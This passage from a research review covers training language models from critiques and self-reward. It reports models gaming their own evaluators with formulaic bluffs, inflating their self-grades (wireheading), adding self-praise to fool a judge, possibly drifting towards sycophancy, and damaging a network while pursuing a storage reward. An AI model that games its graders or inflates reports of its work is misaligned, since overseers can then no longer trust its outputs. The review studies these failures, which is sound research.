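Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time while it was attempting that problem. They chose nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The sample is small, but the result is interesting because the initial model rarely found a right answer after reading the feedback once. Small corrections to the weights could add up over hundreds of attempts, whereas the conversation lost its oldest feedback when it ran out of space.

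### Confidence without the information behind it

Later tests of self-distillation have been much less favourable. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 14,000 maths problems, with full correct solutions in the self-teacher's prompt. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition fell by about 40%.

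They trace the fall to the loss of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". On 100 problems, the model's answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 183 of these words when it worked alone, but 1,873 tokens and nine of these words when it could see a solution. A model that can see the answer doesn't need to express doubt, and the student learns to write just as confidently without having seen the answer.

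Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Kim and colleagues trained the same model on 800 correct answers that it had written while it could see a solution, and its AIME score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training it on 800 correct answers that it had written unaided lowered the score only to 51.0%. In the second experiment, they penalised the hesitant words during GRPO training, and performance dropped again, though by less than under SDPO. In the studies of reasoning models described earlier, rechecking an answer rarely changed it. The hesitant words may matter more while the model is still choosing an approach than after it has reached an answer.

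Hübotter and colleagues presented shorter answers as a benefit, and in chemistry they seem to be one. According to Kim and colleagues, the chemistry set has only six main types of problem, so a model can learn a short routine for each. When they trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on 128 or fewer maths problems, it quickly scored well on those problems too, but its scores on other maths tests got worse.

Updating the teacher during training can also make the effect worse. Hübotter and colleagues gradually updated the self-teacher towards the student, which gave slightly better programming results than keeping it frozen. In maths, Kim and colleagues found the frozen teacher better, because a more confident student becomes an even more confident teacher. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a more extreme failure with Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions. Its maths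 score fell to zero within 20 steps of SDPO training.

The self-teacher had too much information in these maths experiments, but it can also have too little. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), the model made one attempt per question, so the self-teacher never had a correct attempt to compare with a failed one. SDPO made the model worse in this setting, but the model recovered when it first explained in writing what had caused the failure and kept a list of lessons. An error message often shows only that something failed, so the model still has to work out which decision caused the failure.

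*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from execution feedback messages, even with a 120-billion-parameter model trained to write fast programs for graphics chips. Self-distillation reached 26.3% with the messages and 30.4% without them. The version with messages did worse in all three pairs of runs, though results varied more between pairs than between the two versions. The rewards already measured small differences in quality, so the messages may have added little information.

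A student may also fail to improve even when its self-teacher is good. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026), agents often searched better with feedback in their prompts, but training didn't reliably improve their searches without it. During training, the agents fell back on stock phrases and search patterns that had little to do with the question, so the self-teacher had less and less to correct.

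### Training the first answer on the second

SDPO never asks the model for a second attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, do (they are a different group from Song, Moeini and colleagues, who put scores in the prompt). The model answers a question *x*₀ with *y*₀, a critic writes a critique, and the model answers again with *y*₁. Training then treats *y*₁ as though the model had written it in reply to the question alone. The update is

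E[ *A*(*y*₁) ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₀) ], with *A*(*y*₁) = *R*(*y*₁) − mean *R*(*y*₀)

where *R* is the reward and ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₀) is the change in weights that makes *y*₁ more likely as a first answer.

The choice of average affects what the model learns. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and, after critiques, all eight second answers are right. Comparing each second answer with the average of the second answers gives it an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing when the critiques work best. Comparing it with the first answers' average of 0.25 instead gives it an advantage of 0.75. A second answer that was still wrong would get −0.25.

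In another version, the model practises answering and revising for reward instead of imitating its second answers. It also learns to predict the critic's words from the question and its own answer. The model trained in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table shows how good the trained model's first answers were without a critique. In "Knights and Knaves", the solver works out who is lying. LitBench is a story-writing test that a language model marks out of 10.

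| Test | Before training | GRPO, scores only | GRPO, with critiques in the prompt | Trained on second answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

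In the fourth column, the model practised revising with critiques and received rewards for both its first and revised answers. It got better at revising, but its first answers on these tests were no better than after training with scores alone, so a model can learn to depend on critiques without learning the information in them.

Both new methods did much better on the puzzles, where the training problems closely resemble the test problems, but on maths they gained only two to four points over GRPO. Replacing each critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic is almost 30 times as large as the learner, and the learner probably picked up some of the critic's own skill through the critiques. The main comparison doesn't include training the learner directly on the large model's solutions, which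 would show how much using critiques adds. The LitBench scores come from a language model judge, so they are open to the same doubts as other writing scores given by models.

These results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can absorb criticism it could not have written. Song and colleagues also removed the outside critic and had the model that had learned to predict critiques judge its own answers for up to five rounds. It improved more than a model that had only received rewards for useful self-criticism, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

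### Saving critiques for the hardest problems

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents *Critique-GRPO*, which uses ordinary GRPO whenever at least one first attempt at a problem succeeds. When every attempt fails, the model rewrites its attempts using critiques, and a few of the rewrites join the original group, with correct ones taking priority. With eight failures and one correct rewrite, the average reward is 1/9, so the rewrite gets an advantage of about 0.89, and the model can learn from a problem from which it would otherwise have learned nothing. The method also gives extra weight to tokens in the rewrites that the model would have been unlikely to write unaided.

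After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. When told that these answers were wrong, it produced a correct rewrite for 7% of those problems. With step-by-step critiques from another model, it did so for 55%, even though only about 60% of the critiques were valid. Giving it the correct answer without an explanation also led to correct rewrites for only 7%, which is surprising because the model could have copied the answer.

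Averaged over eight maths, science and general tests, the same model scored 32.0% before training, 42.7% with the better of two GRPO versions and 47.1% with Critique-GRPO. The critique text accounts for only part of Critique-GRPO's 4.4-point lead over GRPO. Including one randomly chosen rewrite added 0.6 points, giving priority to correct rewrites added 0.7, and putting extra weight on unlikely tokens added 3.1. A version whose critiques gave only a verdict reached 44.6%.

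The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also benefited, averaging 29.9% with critiques from GPT-4o, compared with 24.8% under GRPO. Qwen3-8B did about as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as with an outside critic's (68.3%), both above GRPO's 63.8%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a second try at hard problems rather than from the critic's knowledge. The abstract reports a 16.7-point gain from self-criticism on AIME 2024, which is five problems out of 30, but the paper's results table shows a gain of only three problems.

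### A teacher that holds the answer

The methods above are meant to make feedback unnecessary. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead trains a model to make better use of feedback.

The first experiment tested how well GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) used feedback without being trained to do so. The tasks were graduate-level applied maths (HardMath2), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI), competitive programming (Codeforces) and mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). After each wrong answer, a teacher with the solution was meant to give guidance without revealing it. Automatic checks flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in only 0.3% of cases. Larger Gemini models generally improved more than smaller ones. GPT-5 finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro even on HardMath2,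 where the two models' first answers were almost equally accurate. All four models still left many problems unsolved after several turns, as in the other experiments with well-informed critics.

Klissarov and colleagues use the same model as teacher and student, but give the teacher privileged information, such as a reference solution or the results of hidden tests. The teacher therefore doesn't have to be a better model than the student. This setup lets the researchers train on any problem with a known answer. The student answers, the teacher comments on a wrong answer, and the student tries again. A correct answer at any turn earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation, while a student that runs out of turns gets 0. Reinforcement learning then makes successful conversations more likely. They call this method *reinforcement learning with language feedback* (RL²F).

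They trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on olympiad maths. Its first answers improved about as much as those of versions given ordinary single-answer training, but its lead over those versions grew with each further turn of feedback. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of maths problems, and it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2 over several turns.

In one example from HardMath2, both the original and the trained Flash first assumed that an equation's solution shrinks to zero at large distances, and the teacher questioned this assumption. The original model wrote that it would "stick with my answer" and gave it twice more, the last time without any reasoning. The trained model considered solutions that approach a nonzero constant, got the constant wrong, and reached the right form on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues call this tendency to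 change an answer "in-context plasticity". Their evidence for it is a handful of conversations, and they don't report how often each model repeated itself.

The training also helped outside maths. In the first three rows below, a teacher gave the model feedback during the test. In the other rows, the model acted in a game or task over several turns without a teacher.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | After single-answer training | After RL²F |
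|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Maze navigation | 75.0% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.0% | 44.8% | 72.0% |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9% | 31.9% | 26.4% |
| Wordle | 56.7% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Code editing | 21.3% | 12.2% | 18.7% |

RL²F beat both other versions on all three tasks with a teacher and on seven of ten without one. Its average gain over the original model was about 7 points with a teacher and about 5 without, but Linguini accounts for two thirds of the first gain, and the mazes and the word wall together account for about two thirds of the second. Transfer from maths to such different tasks is still impressive, because single-answer training on maths produced almost no average gain.

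The last experiment removes the teacher. During training, the model also learned to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the answer. To do this well, it had to work out from the failed attempt alone what a better-informed reader would object to. At test time, it wrote the comments itself and revised its own work. According to Klissarov and colleagues, it then outperformed the model that got help from a teacher that had the answer.

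This is surprising because the real teacher has strictly more information. They suggest that practice on well-informed critiques keeps the model from getting stuck repeating itself, which weak self-criticism often causes. But they report the result only as a curve and don't state whether the loop stopped at the first correct answer. If it did, the model also benefited from an outside check. Song and colleagues found smaller gains from the same idea with a different model and critic, so predicting critiques probably teaches a model something about its own errors. Training a model this way requires known answers, as does SCoRe, the earlier method for training self-correction.

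### Lessons kept in the prompt

Training a model's weights takes many attempts and is impossible for people who can only rent the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead improves a system's instructions. It keeps a pool of prompts and repeats the following cycle.

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on a few training examples.
2. It collects the model's working, the scores, and any text the scoring produced, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
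3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the instructions.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same examples, it joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

A search that always picks the prompt with the best average score tends to get stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore favours prompts that score best in the pool on at least some examples, even if their averages are lower.

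In one system that answers questions by searching twice, the instruction for the second search was originally a one-line request for a query. GEPA expanded it to about a page, with directions to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for that region.

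Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100.

| Task | Untreated | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two searches) | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| HoVer (checking claims with searches) | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% |
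| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% |

GEPA beat GRPO by the most on tasks where a page of advice can explain the procedure, such as how to search. On AIME, where the difficulty lies in the mathematics, GRPO, which changes the model's weights, worked better. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so it may not have been trained for long enough. The paper notes that other projects train with GRPO on up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The comparison is good evidence that GEPA learns faster, but weaker evidence that it would still be ahead after longer training.

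A small model can write useful prompts for a stronger one. Prompts that GEPA developed using only Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Changes to Qwen's weights could not have been transferred to another company's model like this.

### When the feedback is wrong

The harm a false critique does depends on what checks it before it changes the model's weights, and SDPO has no such check. Its loss contains no reward, only the difference between the model's probabilities with and without the feedback. If faulty test software flagged the wrong line, the self-teacher would lower the probability of correct code, and no later step would compare the result with a score. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback, but their main experiments don't test this. *A Brief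 Overview* (2026) describes a variant, GATES, that samples several solutions from the teacher and trains on what they agree on. This would filter out occasional mistakes but not ones the teacher makes every time.

In the method that trains on second answers, the reward guards against bad critiques. If a critique leads the model to a wrong answer, that answer scores below the average of the first attempts, provided at least one of them was right, and training makes it less likely. The version that predicts critiques lacks this safeguard, because the model learns the critic's words whether or not they are true. Critique-GRPO has the safeguard when a program checks answers against a key. When a model writes the critiques, the critic's verdict also sets the reward, so a wrong solution that the critic approves is rewarded too.

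GEPA discards advice that doesn't raise the score, so a mistaken score is more dangerous than a mistaken explanation, which usually wastes only a few attempts. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by deliberately rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 mini do worse. GEPA found one that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into otherwise accurate instructions, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

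A less obvious weakness of RL²F is that the student never sees a correct answer criticised during training. Its reward comes from a reliable check, but the teacher always has the answer and gives feedback only after the student has got something wrong. Training therefore would not penalise the student for learning to give way whenever it is criticised. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and leave the question to further work. A direct test would be to have a teacher confidently criticise correct answers and compare how often the model abandons them before and after training.

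## Models that supply their own training reward

Nearly all the training methods described so far depend on an outside check, such as tests, an answer key or a critic that has the answer. If a model could judge its own answers instead, developers could train it on questions that nobody has answered yet. Training would make the answers it rated highly more likely.

Yuan and colleagues popularised this idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first trained Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and human ratings. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. It was then trained, using preference training, to favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones. After two rounds of this, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, so part of the rise may reflect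 the judge's preference for long answers.

### What a model's own verdict can add

Self-grading helps only if a model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. The generation-verification gap measures this advantage. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and, when it checks its work, accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the difference between 75% and 60%, or 15 percentage points. In general, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

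*p*′ = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the model's accuracy, *t* is the share of right answers it accepts and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *t* and *f* are equal, the gap is zero, however accurate the model is.

Training can make this gain permanent. If the model learns to write only the answers it accepted, it will be right 75% of the time with no filter. But if it still judges answers the same way, filtering again adds nothing, because the model now accepts everything it writes, including the quarter of answers that are wrong.

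Further rounds of filtering and training help only if the model's verdicts vary from round to round, as with repeated reviews by one critic. If the model judged each answer afresh in each round, with the same 80% and 40% rates, a second round would raise its accuracy to 86% and a third to 92%.

Reinforcement learning is riskier than filtering because it pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward. In the example, 64 of the 100 answers are accepted, 48 of them right and 16 wrong, so the average reward is 0.64. The average would rise to 1 if the model wrote only answers like the 48 right ones or only answers like the 16 wrong ones, and the reward alone wouldn't show which had happened.

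### Rewarding the most common answer

In the most widely used form of self-reward, the model answers a question several times and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Every attempt that gave this answer receives a reward of 1, without the model being asked to rate its own answers. *TR-ICRL* also treated the most common answer as correct, but used it inside a prompt, while this method uses it to change the model's weights.

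With two possible answers and three attempts, the effect is easy to work out. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the right answer. A right attempt earns the reward unless both of the other attempts are wrong, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A wrong attempt earns it unless both of the others are right, so its chance is 1 − *p*². The difference between the two is 2*p* − 1. In Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, the average push that training gives to the log-odds of the right answer is therefore

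*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The push is 0.048 towards the right answer if the model is right 60% of the time, and equally strong towards the wrong answer if it is right 40% of the time. The push is zero only when the model is right 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and any small imbalance moves a model at 50% towards one answer or the other.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any number of possible answers, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start goes to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. The answer doesn't need a majority. If the model gives 113 in 40% of attempts, the correct 204 in 35% and various other numbers in the rest, training will make it converge on 113. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the corresponding result that if the right answer starts with a probability below one half, that probability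 only falls.

These proofs describe average behaviour. *PowerFlow* (2026), which also proves that the model ends up with a single answer, applies its theorem to the expected reward and leaves out sampling randomness. In practice, when two answers are nearly tied, chance could decide which one the model ends up with.

Training on majority votes can still raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 60%, 45% and 30% of the time, for an average of 45%. The right answer is the most common one on the first two questions, but a wrong answer is the most common on the third. After long training, the model would always get the first two right and the third wrong, for an average of 67%. Voting on each question before training would have given the same score. In this simple account, the trained model no longer needs to vote, but it can't solve any question that the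 vote would have missed, and it loses its occasional right answers to the third question.

Common versions of GRPO suppress minority answers even more, because they also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If nine of ten attempts agree, each of the nine gets an advantage of 0.33 and the tenth gets −3. When the tenth attempt is the only right one, training discourages it nine times as strongly as it encourages any of the others. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. Attempts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem, so its attempts always agree.

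One possible remedy is to train two models on each other's votes. In *Co-RL*'s equations, a model's chance of giving the right answer rises when its partner's vote tends to be right, even if its own vote would be wrong. If only one model's vote tends to be right on a question, the weaker model improves and the stronger one gets worse. If both favour the wrong answer, both get worse. Earlier evidence on shared errors suggests this would happen often.

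### Why more questions can cause a collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared many kinds of self-reward. Some reward agreement between attempts, and others reward the model's confidence in the words it writes. With every method, accuracy rose at first and later fell, though the choice of method affected when it fell. The researchers conclude that the timing depends mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its correctness. They propose using the number of training steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

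Training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The proofs about single questions don't predict this, since the model should settle on its most common answer to each question, however many other questions are in the training set. They also can't explain why some models end up giving the same answer to every question.

Ding's explanation is that the questions share one set of weights. In a simplified model with two possible answers per question, the log-odds for question *i* are

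*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*

*u*ᵢ affects only question *i*, while *v* moves the answers to all questions in the same direction. For example, *v* could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coefficient λ sets how strongly *v* affects the answers. With *N* questions in the training set, each *u*ᵢ receives 1/*N* of the training signal, but *v* receives signal from every question.

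This sets up a race. Each question is moving towards its own preferred answer, at a speed that falls as *N* grows. At the same time, random variation gives the model a slight shared lean towards one answer. As long as most questions are undecided, with both answers between about 21% and 79%, this lean grows at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*. Once the questions are settled, it shrinks. A larger training set keeps the questions undecided for longer, so the lean has more time to grow and may overturn the minority of answers. The critical number of questions is roughly

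*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[*F*max / *F*(*a*)])

where δ is the initial size of the lean, *a* is the model's initial confidence and *F*max is the largest possible value of the push *F*. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²*N* ln[*F*max / *F*(*a*)] reached about 2.6. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts by giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, that happens at about 500 questions. Doubling λ lowers the number to about 125. These values of λ are only illustrative, so the closeness to He and colleagues' 512 means nothing.

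Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, by majority vote. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but the formula is poor at forecasting collapse. A version adapted to real networks could rank runs by risk, but its predictions were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Rewarding the model for varying its answers across questions stopped the drift towards one answer, but the network then collapsed in another way and lost accuracy.

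### Asking the model whether it is right

A reward based on the model's evaluation of an answer can use more information than a vote, because the model can process the reasoning behind the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote a solution with its final answer in a box. The same model then received as input the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

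At first this worked about as well as using an answer key to set the rewards. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as fast as it did with the key. The starting figure probably understates what the model could do, since an untrained base model may work out the right number but fail to put it in the box.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problem. They repeated the final answer many times or included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that raised its own evaluation. The college essays showed the same kind of reward hacking in context, but here it developed through training.

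Keeping the evaluator fixed while the other copy trained made little difference in the shorter runs. Averaging four models' ratings made the reward rise more smoothly but didn't prevent the collapse, because training eventually produced templates that most of the four rated highly. Two other fixed evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, gave misleading rewards even earlier, and accuracy with them began to decline during the ordinary training run.

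A small number of known answers helped far more. For a fraction of the training problems, the researchers put the true answer in the evaluator's prompt, so the model still gave the verdict but could compare the solution with that answer. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers on 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%, which is about one problem per training step at the reported batch size.

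They think these problems anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. It may also matter that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to a solution being right. Suppose the evaluator isn't given the true answer and assigns 90% to a sound solution but 99% to a bluff. The bluff then earns only about 0.1 more. If the evaluator is given the answer and assigns 99% to the sound solution and 0.1% to the bluff, the bluff earns about 6.9 less. When the evaluator is given the answer on 1% of problems, the bluff's average loss of 0.07 offsets most of its average gain of 0.09. At 10%, the loss is about eight times the gain. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how rare checks can discourage a bluff that usually succeeds.

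The results come from one small model on easy problems, and the model might find a way around the 1% check if it were trained for even longer. The check also works only if the model cannot distinguish the problems that have it from the rest, where it could otherwise bluff.

### When the model writes its own grade

In meta-evaluation, the model has to write a solution that earns a good verdict. The reward is easier to manipulate if the model writes the grade itself and training adjusts how it grades. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and ignored natural rewards such as food.

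*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a short proof. Suppose one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. An agent that works honestly on one step loses at least 1 − *r* on that step (0.8 if honest work earns 0.2). It can't make up the loss later, because an agent that always cheats already gets the maximum reward on every later step. Cheating is therefore the best policy however much the agent values future rewards.

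They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. A summary's true score was its ROUGE overlap with a reference summary. In the control version, the true score set the reward. In the "Honest" version, the model also graded its answer between 0 and 1, but the true score still set the reward. In the "Selfgrade" version, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so comparing them shows the effect of letting the grade set the reward. Training lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples.

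Inflation is the model's average grade minus its average true score:

| Task | Grade sets the reward | Grade has no effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | About 0.92 | About 0.55 |
| Sentiment | About 0.20 | Near zero or negative |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | Near zero or negative |

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still reached 75% accuracy.

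Grades unsurprisingly rose when they set the reward, since nothing in that reward depended on the answer. The comparison with the Honest version is more useful because it shows that self-grading alone inflated grades on summarisation but not on the two tasks with definite answers. Some of that 0.55 may come from mismatched scales, because a good summary can share few words with the reference and score low on ROUGE. The name "Honest" is also an overstatement, since that version's reward didn't depend on the grade and training therefore didn't reward accurate grading.

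Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models, which could inflate their grades to influence decisions such as whether to deploy them. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it covers two small models and a form of cheating that requires only writing a high number.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports self-praise that resembles the bluffing in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, but in a large training project with a separate judge. The team trained models to simulate software environments, for instance by predicting what a terminal would print after a given command. A language model judge scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. During training, the model began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating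 terms from the judge's instructions that led to higher scores. The paper doesn't describe the judge as a copy of the model in training, so this isn't strictly self-reward.

The Qwen Team responded with three changes. They calculated a tenth of the reward with programs that checked whether some predictions were correct. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output was predictable, so that praise in those predictions earned no reward. They also removed the model's reasoning before the judge read the prediction. The first change works much like the known answers in meta-evaluation, because a program marks an incorrect prediction wrong however it is worded.

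### What anchored the real gains

Self-reward has also improved models without any labels during training. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoVo, uses information about how a solution reaches its answer. It collects the different final answers from a group of attempts and calculates, at each step of a solution, which of them is most likely according to the model. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer ranks first. *Volatility* measures how late in the solution another answer last ranked first. If a solution has five steps and a different answer ranks first only at the second, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 1/5, or 0.2, because the steps are numbered from zero.

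On MMLU, correct solutions had an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.24 for incorrect ones. CoVo rewards solutions with high consistency and low volatility, and adds a bonus for exploring unusual steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, vote of four | Majority-vote reward | CoVo | GRPO with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
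| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

Both kinds of self-reward did about as well as training with known answers, though that training added only two to five points. CoVo beat majority voting by just one or two problems out of 500, but its reward stayed accurate for longer, while majority voting eventually collapsed.

Training helped here because it strengthened the original model's habits, and on these questions the model's right answers were already more common and more consistent than its wrong ones. This fits He and colleagues' conclusion that self-reward sharpens existing preferences. It also suggests that CoVo could fail when a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and never changes it, since that answer would get the highest score for consistency.

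Small training sets also protect against collapse. He and colleagues found that self-reward remained useful when a model trained on a few problems from the area it would be tested on. The model avoided collapse even when its most common answer to every problem was wrong at the start. They also tested rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. These runs kept improving without the usual decline, although He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

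Self-evaluation can also help when the correct answers are known. In one of Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the model received the correct answer along with each training problem. When it was rewarded for correct answers, it learned to justify whatever number it was given, including random numbers at test time. Basing the reward instead on the model's own judgment of whether its reasoning led logically from the question to an answer largely prevented this, and its accuracy with random numbers in the prompt stayed above 80%.

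In another experiment, the reward combined known answers with the model's own judgment of whether the provided text supported each response. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts common knowledge, the combination scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for known answers alone and 28.2% before training. On the reading tests the model had trained for, the combination did worse than known answers alone, averaging 57.0% against 62.1%. Nearly two thirds of that loss came from DROP, a test of reading with arithmetic, where the model scored lower than before training.

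A stricter design does not use the model's verdict at all. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B access to a simulated computer network and the goal of freeing storage space. The model wrote code, the software ran it, and only attempts that produced a net gain in space went into the next training set. In tests of one series of models, the average space gained per run rose from 5.2 gigabytes before training to 18.1 after the first round and 25.6 after the twelfth. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from the first round, and results between the first and twelfth rounds fluctuated, with wide margins of error.

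Dodgson and colleagues claim that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but that is true only if free space is what people want. The reward doesn't distinguish between deleting junk and deleting something valuable, and some runs ended because the model had damaged the network beyond use. The researchers also wanted to see how long the model would take to unlearn its refusal to write potentially destructive code. Measuring a real effect prevents a model from earning reward through persuasive text alone, but people still have to choose the right effect to measure.

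## What models believe about how they are graded

A bluff or an inflated self-grade shows that training has rewarded the wrong thing, but not whether the model was trying to get a reward. Training can make bluffs more common in a model that has no notion of being graded. It can also teach a model what graders tend to look for, and the model may act on that knowledge even in tasks that show no reward.

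### Shaped by reward or chosen for it

Suppose reinforcement learning produces a model whose programs always check for an empty list. The check may be a habit that training strengthened because programs with it passed more tests. Or the model may add the check because it expects a hidden test with an empty list. The program is the same either way, unless the model comes to believe that the grader never tests empty lists and marks down extra lines. Then a model acting from habit would keep the check, and a model that added it to pass the hidden test would drop it.

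*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure reward-seeking, or how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that guides what the model does, whether or not the model states it. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use.

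High reward alone doesn't show that a model has beliefs about its grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent with no need for any concept of a grader learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. Ordinary training also can't separate a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards from one that aims for what the developers want. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, both models get the same score, so training penalises neither.

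The blog post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) contrasts "reward-instilled reflexes" with "flexible reward-pursuit". Reflexes persist even when new evidence removes the reason for them. The post's example is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that can accurately explain why its stock phrases don't work on a particular user, but then uses them again.

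### Planting opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. For a question of coding style, the procedure has four steps.

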